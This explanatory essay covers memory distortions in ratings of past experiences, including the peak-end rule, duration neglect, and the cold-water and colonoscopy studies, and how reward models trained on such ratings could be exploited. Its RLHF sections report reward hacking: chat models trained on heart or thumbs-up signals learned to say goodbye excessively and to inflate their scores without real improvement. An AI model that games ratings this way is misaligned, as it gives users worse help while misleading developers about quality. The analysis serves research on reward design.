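# Memory distortions in ratings of past experiences, and what AI systems trained on such ratings could learn

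## How an experience becomes a rating, and a rating becomes a training signal

A retrospective rating is a single judgment of a whole experience that a person gives after it has ended, such as the stars for a hotel stay, the score on a clinic's questionnaire, or the evaluation of a chat. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have shown that these ratings differ systematically from what people report during the experience. This matters for AI because developers train chat assistants on people's ratings, and a system trained to earn high ratings learns to do whatever makes people give them.

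Suppose a user asks an assistant why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The assistant misreads the question, offers a fix that fails, apologises and offers the same fix again. After half an hour, it finds a help page that solves the problem, thanks the user for their patience, makes a decent joke and wishes them a good evening. When a rating box appears, the user taps five stars. The rating may be sincere, but most of that half hour was unpleasant, and the user would have given a much lower rating at minute fifteen.

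### Moments and their sum

That answer at minute fifteen would have been a momentary rating, a report given during an experience of how good or bad it is. Laboratories can collect these ratings at very short intervals. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, the psychologists Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) gave students a sliding knob to rate their feelings as they watched film clips. The knob controlled a row of fifteen lights, red for bad feelings and green for good, and a computer recorded its position every second.

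Total experience is the sum of how good or bad each moment was, over the full length of the experience. If $u_t$ is the momentary rating in interval $t$, with zero for neutral, and each of the $n$ intervals lasts $\Delta t$, then

$$\text{total experience} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t \, \Delta t$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spreadsheet user had rated the chat every five minutes on a scale from −5 to +5, and gave −1, −2, −4, −3, −3 and +3. These ratings sum to −10, and multiplying by five minutes gives a total of −50. Now suppose a more curt assistant had found the same help page after fifteen minutes and pasted the link without thanking the user, who gave ratings of −1, −2 and −1, for a total of −20. The user gets the same answer either way, and the curt chat is clearly the less bad experience.

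Fredrickson and Kahneman use a course of painful daily injections to argue for adding moments up rather than averaging them. Anyone who agrees that the difference between suffering nine injections and suffering seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth has already accepted an additive measure. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) turns this argument into a theorem with three conditions: adding a neutral stretch to an experience changes nothing; making any moment better never makes the whole worse; and swapping one stretch for a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. These conditions hold exactly when one ranks experiences by the integral over time of $v(u(t))$, where $v$ is some function that never decreases and is zero at neutral. The function is needed because −4 may be worse than −2 without being twice as bad. If equal steps on the scale stand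 for equal differences in feeling, as the spreadsheet sums assume, one can leave out $v$ and use the plain sum.

The first two conditions alone imply a weaker principle, temporal monotonicity. Under this principle, adding a painful moment makes an experience worse and adding a pleasant one makes it better. Someone who distrusts the arithmetic can still accept this principle, so a violation is evidence against a rating even for them. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a cold-water experiment in which most subjects violated the principle by choosing to repeat the longer of two painful trials.

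One objection to summing momentary ratings is that a sum ignores order, whereas a holiday that keeps improving seems better than one that keeps getting worse. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reply that relief and disappointment are themselves feelings, so any effect of what came earlier should already show up in the momentary ratings of what came later. This reply works only if the rating scale captures those feelings. A more basic objection is that pleasure and pain may not be what matters. The three concede much of this, writing that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made the quality of the experience a relevant criterion. In 2018 Kahneman went further, telling an interviewer that it was more important for people to be satisfied with what they remember and with the story they tell about their lives.

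So the sum measures how good the experience was while it lasted. A retrospective rating used for the same purpose can be distorted, and the sum is the natural standard for measuring that distortion. If the spreadsheet user was really giving five stars to the help page, the rating is about something else and isn't wrong, but a developer can't tell that from the stars alone.

### Four distortions

The peak-end rule is the finding that a retrospective rating is close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one. For the long chat these are −4 and +3, which average −0.5. For the brusque chat they are −2 and −1, which average −1.5, so the chat with the worse total gets the better rating. (Two cautions. The experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin review used episodes that were pleasant throughout or unpleasant throughout, so a mixed chat stretches the rule. And −0.5 is a long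 way from five stars; politeness, or relief at having the answer, would have to supply the rest.)

Duration neglect is the finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people rate it afterward. Fredrickson and Kahneman cut each of their film clips to two lengths, which averaged about 37 and 110 seconds for the pleasant clips. Tripling the length of the pleasant clips moved the average rating of overall pleasure from 49.7 to 52.9 on a 100-point scale, a difference well within what chance could produce. Longer unpleasant clips got somewhat worse ratings, but only because the discomfort grew as the clips went on.

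Rosy retrospection means remembering an event more favorably than one rated it at the time. *Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events* (Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues, 1997) found this effect in three studies, and the more favorable view appeared within days.

Choice-supportive bias leads people to remember an option they chose as having more good features than it really had, and an option they rejected as having more bad features than it really had. Mather, Shafir and Johnson found this pattern in choices between job candidates, blind dates and roommates in *Misremembrance of Options Past*.

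### Errors of memory and errors of evaluation

Rating a past experience involves "an operation of memory and an act of evaluation", to quote the cold-water paper. A person can recall the moments wrongly, which is a memory error, or recall them correctly but weigh them oddly, which is an evaluation error.

Duration neglect and the peak-end rule look mainly like errors of evaluation. Fredrickson and Kahneman's subjects knew roughly how long the clips had lasted but gave duration little weight. An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman is stronger evidence, because its subjects didn't have to remember an experience. They saw a written series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by another person at five-minute intervals, and judged how bad the episode had been overall. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the first only adds five more minutes of discomfort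 to the second. The worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgments, and adding duration explained a further 3%.

People can see the mistake when someone lays it out for them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that subjects who choose directly between a long and a short version of such a series almost always pick the short one. The peak-end pattern returns when people judge each series on its own, which is also how they give star ratings.

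Choice-supportive bias is clearly an error of memory. Mather and colleagues found that participants credited the option they had chosen with good features of the other option, and in some scenarios with features that neither option had. Rosy retrospection is also mostly a matter of memory. *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!*, by Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, describes a fading affect bias, in which the feelings attached to unpleasant events fade faster than those attached to pleasant ones. This is a less clear case of memory error, since a traveller may remember a four-hour airport queue accurately but no longer mind it.

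The two kinds of error can also occur in the same rating. When Fredrickson and Kahneman asked a second group, without warning, to rank the clips from memory at the end of the session, the puppy and the penguins tended to rise in the ranking and the breaking waves to fall. Fredrickson and Kahneman guess that people were partly ranking the idea of each film rather than the experience of watching it, and a puppy with a flower is a more appealing idea than waves on a beach.

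Asking sooner, or showing the rater a transcript, should help with errors of memory but does much less for errors of evaluation. Varey and Kahneman's subjects effectively had a complete transcript, and they still preferred the episode with the extra discomfort.

### From ratings to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, first learns to predict text. That alone does not make it pleasant or useful to talk to, so developers train it further on people's judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce what people rate highly.

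No company can have people rate every answer a model tries out during training, so developers put a second model in the raters' place. A reward model is a model trained on human ratings to predict them, and its predictions then serve as the score that the AI system is trained to raise. In the usual version, raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts those numbers so that

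$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

matches the choices people made. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, over thousands of rounds.

The score stands in for people's opinion but can differ from it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The twelfth version won about 70% of its comparisons when a reward model judged them, but engagement among real users fell. Engineers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

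Research at Meta offers a clear example of how conversation endings can affect a training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message from the company's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and users often give one to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The team then trained two chat models, one with a low weight on the heart score and one with a high weight, kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested both on live users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the low weight and 28% with the high weight. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% without the heart score, 2.0% with the low weight and 2.8% with the high weight, and both models asked about half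 as many follow-up questions as before. In one sample exchange, a user says hello and the high-scoring reply is a farewell. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

Nie and colleagues found the same problem in thumbs-up reactions, which they called "ending bias": users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good-nights are common. Users also skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups scored long-winded answers above useful questions. The team used such signals only to help rank candidate training examples and did not train on them directly.

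Both results show that if approval clusters at the ends of chats, for whatever reason, a reward model will learn to score endings highly. Neither result is an example of the peak-end rule, because a heart or a thumbs-up applies to one message rather than the whole chat, and neither team had momentary ratings to compare it with.

Ratings of a whole sequence raise a further difficulty. As Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, point out, earlier work on reward models typically assumes that a person judges a sequence by adding up independent rewards for its steps:

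$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system did in it. This has the same shape as total experience. The engineers' assumption, in other words, is that raters do what the psychologists found they do not do, and Early and colleagues name the peak-end rule among the reasons for doubt. Fit such a model to the two spreadsheet chats and it has to find step rewards that make the long one come out ahead. The warm farewell is the obvious place to put them.

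Early and colleagues' remedy is a model with a running memory, so the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps. With simulated ratings, it recovered rules that a plain sum could not represent, such as one that counts a treasure only after the player has collected a key. Such a model could presumably capture the peak-end rule too. But predicting a distorted rating more accurately does not remove the distortion, and an assistant trained on the improved prediction would optimize more precisely for the rater's bias.

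### Why anyone would ask later

Collecting ratings early leaves less time for memory to distort them, but people often cannot yet tell whether they got what they needed. A shopper who has just heard that a television does everything they want will rate the advice highly, and finds out whether it was true when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF relies mainly on such immediate assessments and so rewards a model for raising people's hopes. Hindsight feedback is appealing because the rater gives it after seeing how things turned out.

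By then, however, the conversation is days or weeks old. The irritations may have faded, and the shopper now owns the television they chose and is inclined to remember it favourably. This matters less if the developer wants to know whether the television was the right one, because the shopper can still judge the television itself. But if the developer wants to know what the assistant was like to deal with, the shopper has only memory to go on, unless someone kept a record.

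An assistant trained on ratings like the five stars for the spreadsheet chat could raise its score by finding the help page sooner. It could also raise its score with an engineered ending, meaning one designed to improve the later rating rather than the experience. A graceful goodbye is probably easier to learn than finding the page sooner. This raises the question of whether training on such ratings rewards better experiences or only better memories of them.

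## The cold-water experiment: more pain preferred to less

The people who judged the series 2-5-8-4 milder than 2-5-8 were reading numbers about a stranger and had nothing at stake. They might have taken more care over their own discomfort. In 1993 Kahneman and colleagues tested this by putting students through two painful trials, which were identical except that one continued for an extra half minute of milder pain. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two thirds of the students chose the longer one.

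### From a stranger's discomfort to one's own

Varey and Kahneman had described episodes that lasted between 15 and 35 minutes and involved something like a loud drill or an awkward standing position. Subjects learned that the person in each episode recovered as soon as it ended, so nobody could defend the answer by supposing that the shorter episode left the person worse off afterward.

The 94% that the worst and last ratings explained comes from a later reanalysis, which Fredrickson and Kahneman report. It measures how well a simple rule fits old data. Written out, the peak-end rule is

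$$\text{retrospective rating} \approx \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

where $u_{\text{peak}}$ is the momentary rating at the most intense point and $u_{\text{end}}$ the one at the end. On the discomfort scale, where higher is worse, 2-5-8 comes to (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and 2-5-8-4 comes to (8 + 4)/2 = 6. The sums go the other way, 15 against 19.

The same thing happens whenever someone extends a painful episode with a stretch that is milder than the old ending. The worst moment is unchanged, so the predicted rating improves by half the drop in pain from the old ending to the new one, but total pain increases by all the pain in the added stretch. Under the rule, the extra stretch can last thirty seconds or thirty minutes without changing the rating, provided it ends at the same level of pain.

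Fredrickson and Kahneman used film clips to test the rule on people's own feelings. Each of the 32 students saw each clip once, half in the short version and half in the long one. For the average student, peak and end together correlated .78 with the overall ratings of pleasant clips and .69 with those of unpleasant ones. With peak and end held constant, the correlation between duration and the overall rating fell to nearly zero (.06 and −.02). One pleasant clip violated temporal monotonicity. Students who watched waves on a beach for 100 seconds felt, on average, better than neutral throughout, but they rated the clip 45 out of 100, compared with 51 from students who watched for 29 seconds. With sixteen viewers per version, that difference could be noise.

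The clips are a weak test of the peak-end rule. Fredrickson and Kahneman chose scenes that hardly changed, which made the length easy to vary but kept the worst, last and average moments close together. They also tried the average over the whole clip as a predictor and learned nothing new from it. The films therefore can't separate the peak-end rule from plain averaging, though under both accounts length alone doesn't affect the rating. Later work has not settled the matter. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, supports the rule but finds that the overall average has about as strong an influence.

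A student can also leave duration out of a rating without making an error, because "how much discomfort did you experience?" may seem to ask how strong the discomfort was. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, agree that in ordinary conversation a person properly answers "how painful was it?" by describing the worst moment. A choice about which pain to go through again is harder to misread.

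### Two trials and a choice

Thirty-two male students at the University of California took part, for $10 each. The experimenter told them that the study compared discomfort in the two hands and that they would put a hand in cold water three times. In the short trial, the student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water by about one degree. Half the students had the short trial first. Nobody told them that the trials would differ.

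During each trial the student reported his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14, using a knob and lights like those in the film study. After each trial he spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. The experimenter then told him he could choose which trial to repeat as the third, though no third trial took place. She first asked which he would choose if he were paid to come back the next day, and then which he wanted that day. Kahneman and colleagues replaced two students whose answers conflicted.

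The two trials felt the same up to the sixtieth second, with average discomfort readings of 8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, discomfort fell by 2.65 points on average. Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose to repeat the long trial, although none would have if they had all chosen to minimise pain. The preference held regardless of which hand they had used and which trial had come first.

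Turning a knob every few seconds might itself make people remember the worst and last moments better. Kahneman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the knob on 37 new people, and 24 chose the long trial. Alone, this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 37 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Across both groups, 46 of 69 people chose the long trial, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

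The effect also occurs with unpleasant noise. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe an experiment in which people heard ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels and also the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66. They tended to prefer hearing the longer noise again. This preference held steady over a series of ten decisions, five of which were between a longer sound and a shorter one, so a little practice did not remove it.

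### The arithmetic

Not everyone noticed the water getting warmer. The discomfort reading dropped by two points or more for 21 students, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 showed little or no drop, and five of them chose it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report a statistically significant difference between the groups, but the estimate of its size can't be precise because one group had only 11 people.

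The table shows what the peak-end rule predicts for each group, assuming that discomfort was worst at the 60-second reading and changed at a constant rate after that. The figures for the eleven come from removing the 21 from the whole group. The last column gives the discomfort added by the extra half minute, in points multiplied by seconds.

| | Worst moment | Last moment | Peak-end average | Added discomfort |
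|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial, all 32 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | none |
| Long trial, all 32 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 7.0 | about 210 |
| Long trial, the 21 who felt the warming | 8.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 | about 190 |
| Long trial, the 11 who hardly did | about 8 | about 8 | about 8 | about 240 |

If the average reading in the first minute never rose above its level at 60 seconds, total discomfort for that minute was at most 506 point-seconds. In that case, the long trial contained at least 40% more discomfort than the short one, but its peak-end average was about 1.4 points lower.

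The eleven deserve more attention than they usually get. For them, the long trial was the short one plus another half minute of equally strong pain. The peak-end rule predicts that they would have no preference about which trial to repeat, and they split six to five. If they had chosen by total pain, all eleven would have picked the short trial.

The eleven people who felt no gentler finish also help with a problem that Ariely and colleagues point out. Choosing the longer trial does not by itself prove duration neglect, because a person might give some weight to the extra thirty seconds and more weight to the gentler finish. For these eleven, nothing offset the extra time, so any weight on duration should have tipped the choice toward the short trial. Their six-to-five split hints that the weight was small, but eleven people are too few to establish this.

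### Knowing the duration and not using it

After choosing, the students compared the two trials on scales from −5 to +5. On average they remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, easier to cope with and, less reliably, less cold at its coldest. Kahneman and colleagues call these judgments "simply wrong", since the long trial contained everything in the short one. Some of this may be choice-supportive bias, because the students had already made their choice.

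The students judged length more accurately. On average, they correctly rated the long trial as longer. Kahneman and colleagues write that most subjects knew which trial had lasted longer. Of the 32 students, 17 answered correctly, nine saw no difference, and six thought the long trial was shorter.

The correlations are stronger evidence that forgetting doesn't explain the choices. If it did, the students who had lost track of the time should have been the ones who chose the long trial. But choices correlated only .16 with judgments of duration, compared with .80 with judgments of overall discomfort. Judged duration and judged discomfort were almost unrelated (.08). To the extent that the students knew how long each trial was, they seem to have known it as a separate fact that didn't affect how bad they thought the trial had been. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make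 much sense," when he compared the durations after choosing.

Kahneman and colleagues therefore call duration neglect "an attentional phenomenon". People can use duration and agree that it matters, but it doesn't come to mind when they ask themselves how an experience was. The film study also supports this, since its viewers guessed that the long clips ran about twice as long as the short ones (they actually ran three times as long).

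If people neglect duration because they aren't paying attention to it, reminding them of it should help. Ariely and colleagues disagree about much else, but they all accept that duration matters once something draws attention to it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average, so that someone else can multiply the two.

Comparing two trials did not protect the cold-water students from the peak-end pattern, which matters for developers because raters for chat assistants often pick the better of two answers. The students were comparing memories. People rarely make the mistake of preferring the longer trial when they choose between written profiles of the two, as Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report from unpublished experiments. A rater who picks a favourite after two long chats is much closer to the students' position.

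### Snapshots

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain this with a line from Milan Kundera's novel *Immortality*: "memory does not make films, it makes photographs." A film of an experience would include the dull stretches, each counting for as long as it lasted, whereas someone looking through a few photographs blends the impressions they give. A photograph of a hand in cold water looks the same whether the hand was there for sixty seconds or ninety.

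The blend is a weighted average in which most moments have a weight of zero and the weights add up to one, however long the episode was. A new moment can therefore gain weight only if others lose it. In the long trial, the last seconds became the ending, so the full-strength pain at second sixty no longer counted as the ending, only as the worst moment.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin later described the stored picture as more of a collage than a record of any one instant. Kahneman has also compared duration neglect to other cases in which people judge a collection by a typical member and overlook its size, such as reactions to an ecological disaster that barely depend on how many animals died. Ariely and Loewenstein find the comparison intriguing but want more evidence that one mechanism explains such different findings. Similarly, rats given repeated electric shocks show fear that depends on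 how strong the shocks were, not how long they lasted.

The snapshot account also gives a reason to expect people to neglect duration more after a delay. A long unpleasant film is unpleasant partly because viewers want it to stop, and that impatience is probably harder to recall than the images. When Fredrickson and Kahneman had people rank the unpleasant clips, duration correlated .24 with the rankings of those who knew beforehand that they would be ranking them, and .12 with the rankings of those who did not. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

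### Where the rule should and should not apply

Kahneman and colleagues thought that more than the worst and last moments can affect how people remember an experience. They expected duration to matter when an experience runs far longer or shorter than people thought it would, and they suspected that first moments sometimes dominate a memory. They also cited evidence that people respond to how fast things are improving or getting worse, which the peak-end average leaves out.

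Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, suggest that people get used to their current level and then feel each change as a gain or a loss, with losses counting for more. Fading pain would then feel like a series of small gains, which would explain the cold-water choices about as well as the rival snapshot theory does. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, applied heat to people's forearms and found that their ratings depended mainly on the final intensity and on the trend over the second half. Duration had little effect when the heat was constant but had some effect when it changed.

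Sometimes the peak doesn't affect the overall rating either. Carmon and Kahneman studied people in a simulated queue. Those who joined an unusually short line felt good for quite a while, even when it moved slowly, because they expected to be done soon. Once they gave up hope, their mood turned sharply negative, and their overall ratings reflected only the disappointment.

The end of an experience may also need to feel final to affect how people rate it. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, pairs of strangers talked for several hours, and some believed that they would meet again another day. When people thought they would not meet again, their ratings of the whole relationship closely followed how they had felt in the final conversation. Fredrickson found no such link among those who expected another meeting. A chat that a user plans to resume tomorrow may not have an ending in this sense.

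Fredrickson and Kahneman also warned against applying results from experiences lasting seconds or minutes to those lasting days or months, because people adapt over longer periods. Their example is a convict who adjusts to prison a little better every year and might remember a longer sentence as less bad. The subjects in the experiments were also passive. They watched, listened or kept a hand still, and had no task at which they could succeed or fail.

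### Whether the choice was a mistake

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin considered several more charitable explanations for what the students did. The students were not trying to prove their toughness, since all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to. None described the last thirty seconds as pleasant. The long trial did not leave them feeling better afterward either, since the relief was stronger after the short one.

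*Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) raises the more general concern that hardly any period of life can be scored alone, because people go on to remember it and those memories are experiences too. A less unpleasant memory is then worth something, but for a minute or so of cold water it can't be worth much, and it would have to outweigh half a minute of real pain.

Ariely and Loewenstein offer a better defence of duration neglect. Someone deciding whether to repeat an experience usually knows how long it will last this time, or can stop when they like. They therefore need to remember only how good or bad it was while it lasted, and if their rating also reflected the old duration, they would have to remove that effect. On this view, neglect does harm only when people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and would be right to expect it to last about as long as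 the previous one. Ariely and Loewenstein think this combination is rare, while Kahneman thinks people make choices based on memories that neglect duration every day. The defence depends on someone taking duration into account when making the final decision, and a system trained on star ratings alone has no step at which that happens.

Kahneman and colleagues raised the possibility that a doctor could add a stretch of fading pain to the end of a procedure solely to leave the patient with a better memory of it. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor described it beforehand. Yet the cold-water results suggest that most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one, and people generally consider first-hand experience a better basis for consent than a description. Kahneman and colleagues doubted that there was a simple answer to which preference the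 doctor should respect.

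## The colonoscopy trial: a deliberately gentler ending

In November 1994, a Toronto hospital began testing whether doctors could improve patients' memories of a painful colonoscopy by making it last slightly longer. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and other disease. For half of the 682 patients, the doctor left the tube still for a while before taking it out. These patients remembered a little less discomfort than the others. The evidence that they were more willing to come back is weak. Whether a better memory is worth extra discomfort depends on what makes an experience good or bad for someone.

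### Pain by the minute

The trial grew out of an observational study. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, followed 154 people who had a colonoscopy and 133 who had lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients rated their pain every minute, and about an hour after the procedure they judged the total amount of pain. According to a summary by the neuroscientist Reza Shadmehr (2013), the colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes, so any substantial effect of duration on the ratings should have been detectable.

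Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that colonoscopy patients' overall ratings correlated .67 with the average of their worst and last pain, but only .03 with the procedure's duration. They illustrate this with two patients. Patient A had a short procedure that ended close to its most painful point. Patient A remembered a worse experience than Patient B, whose procedure was much longer and contained more pain, but whose pain had faded by the end.

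The judgments were fairly stable. Shadmehr reports that colonoscopy patients' ratings after six months correlated .77 with their original ones and had the same average. Lithotripsy patients' ratings after a year correlated .54 with the originals and were 15% higher on average, which is the opposite of rosy retrospection.

People who were not in pain neglected duration too. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure, while an observer estimated their discomfort every minute. The observer's highest and final estimates predicted these patients' later judgments about as well as other patients' own reports had. The physicians' answers about whether they should have used more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted (a correlation of .05), so having an expert bystander give the rating does not prevent duration neglect.

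But an observational study can't show that the ending itself changes the memory. Patients whose procedures ended painfully may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their sensitivity to pain. To rule this out, researchers had to choose at random which patients got a gentler ending.

### Up to three minutes at rest

For *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) approached 733 outpatients who already needed a colonoscopy, and 682 agreed to take part. Each patient had a sealed envelope containing a random assignment, which staff opened only when the tube had reached the far end of the large bowel or could go no further. Until then, nobody in the room knew which group the patient was in, so they could not treat the two groups differently.

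For 337 patients, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, and used no suction, added air or extra anaesthetic during that time. The staff stayed where they were and behaved as usual so that the patient would not notice anything different. The other 345 patients had the usual ending.

Throughout the procedure, patients moved a marker on a computer screen between "no pain" and "extreme pain", and the computer prompted them for a rating every minute. Once the drugs had worn off, they marked their total discomfort on a ten-centimetre line. They also ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, including an average trip to the dentist and two days in bed with flu.

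| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first three minutes (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Pain in the middle three minutes | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

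Only the differences in final pain, remembered discomfort and rank were statistically significant. The half-point reduction in remembered discomfort was small, about a tenth of the average rating and, because patients' ratings varied so much, only a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect is easier to see in the share of patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, which was 14.0% with the usual ending and 8.3% with the extended one.

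Kahneman (2010) made a stronger claim in his widely watched talk *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, saying that extending Patient A's colonoscopy would make his memory of it "a lot better". That may be true of Patient A, whose pain peaked at the end. But under usual care, the typical patient in the trial already had pain of only 2.5 in the last few minutes, which left much less to improve. Redelmeier and colleagues report no separate result for patients whose procedures would otherwise have ended painfully.

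### Average pain predicted memory best

The trial also complicates the earlier finding about peaks and endings. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain over the whole procedure (.56) than with the worst pain (.44) or pain in the last three minutes (.33). Pain in the first three minutes correlated almost as strongly (.32) as pain in the last three. The correlation with duration was again weak (.10).

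These correlations compare one patient with another, so they partly reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who gives high numbers throughout a procedure will probably give a high number afterward too. Random assignment should make such habits about equally common in both groups, so the evidence that the ending matters is the half-point difference between the groups.

Even this difference doesn't clearly favour the peak-end rule over plain averaging. Applied to the group averages in the table, the peak-end rule predicts a fall in remembered discomfort of about 0.45 points, while averaging predicts a fall of about 0.2. The observed fall of 0.5 is closer to the peak-end prediction, but its margin of error, roughly 0.1 to 0.9, includes both.

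The patients who got the extended ending also happened to report slightly less pain from the start, before anyone had opened the envelopes assigning patients to groups. Redelmeier and colleagues found that the memory result held after adjusting for demographics, earlier colonoscopies and anaesthetic. The adjustments they report do not include pain earlier in the procedure, which could account for some of the half-point difference.

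### Who came back

Redelmeier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether patients would return for another colonoscopy. Ontario's physicians bill the provincial health ministry for each one, so the team could use billing records to find repeat procedures at any clinic in the province. They followed patients for a median of 5.3 years.

Of the patients who had the gentler ending, 53% returned, compared with 48% of those who had the usual ending. This is a much smaller difference than people often suggest when they retell the trial, and a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in five. The team had planned this comparison as their main test and had recruited enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points, but they found no reliable effect.

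The result became statistically significant only after adjustment. A previous colonoscopy, coming for a follow-up, and an abnormal finding all strongly predicted whether a patient would return. By chance, all three were more common in the group with the usual ending. For example, 54% of that group had an abnormal finding, compared with 46% of the other. The raw comparison therefore probably understates the effect of the extended ending. Adjusting for the three factors gave an odds ratio of 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.96).

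An odds ratio of 1.41 would raise a patient's chance of returning from 48% to about 57%. It does not mean that 41% more patients came back. Adjusting for the three factors is reasonable, but the team picked them because they predicted returns in the same data. The lower end of the interval is also barely above 1, which would mean no effect.

The benefit appeared mainly among the 426 patients who had at most one of the three predictors. In this group, 43% returned after the extended ending and 32% after the usual one, a difference of one extra return for every nine patients treated. Among the remaining 256, the figures were 72% and 71%. This makes sense, since a patient with polyps has a strong reason to return whatever they remember. But when a trial's patients are split in many ways, some striking differences will appear by chance. Patients who came because of blood in the stool returned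 much more often after the extended ending (63% against 36%), while those who came for miscellaneous reasons returned less often (47% against 59%).

None of the pain measures recorded during the procedure significantly predicted which patients would return, but their memory of it did. Of the patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Some of this difference may reflect a general dislike of hospitals, which could lead patients both to rank the procedure badly and to miss an appointment. Still, it fits the idea that people use their memory of an experience to decide whether to repeat it.

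### How much discomfort the ending added

Patients with the extended ending remembered less pain, and the measurements do not show that they had suffered more. Average pain and duration were unrelated in the trial, so multiplying them gives a fair estimate of total pain, which was about 99 point-minutes for the usual ending and 97 for the extended one.

The extra time was too short to stand out. Doctors could leave the tube in place for up to three minutes, but the average procedure was only about a minute longer. A minute at the final pain level adds less than two point-minutes, or under 2% of the total. Colonoscopies vary so much in length that the trial could not measure the added time precisely.

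Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, though, describe the extra time as "mildly uncomfortable" and say that patients would certainly have preferred to have the tube out. By temporal monotonicity, the extended ending made the experience slightly worse for each patient who got it. Whether it left them worse off overall is disputed.

### The case for experience as lived

On one view, how well an experience goes for someone depends only on how it feels while it lasts. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend this view with the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between the two. The shocks still harm him, so he would be better off if someone threw the faulty toaster away.

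Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and thinking about it*, start from a common estimate that a moment of experience lasts up to three seconds, which gives a person some 20,000 moments in a waking day. People completely forget almost all of them. They call the person who lives through these moments the "experiencing self", and the person who later looks back and evaluates them the "remembering self". These are two points of view that one person can take, and people answer questionnaires only from the second.

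Kahneman and Riis give the example of a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a horrible noise. People say that such an incident ruined the whole experience, but Kahneman and Riis argue that it ruined only the memory, because the listener had already enjoyed half an hour of music. Similarly, a gentler ending to a colonoscopy can make the patient remember it as less unpleasant, but it can't undo the pain already felt.

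Kahneman and Riis also ask readers to imagine one country where people say they are dissatisfied with their lives but are consistently cheerful, and another where people say they are satisfied but are usually sad or angry. They expect most people to think the cheerful country is doing better, though this is a guess rather than a finding. Life satisfaction and mood did not always move together in their survey of 1,018 working women in Texas, where divorced women reported slightly lower life satisfaction than married women but slightly better moods.

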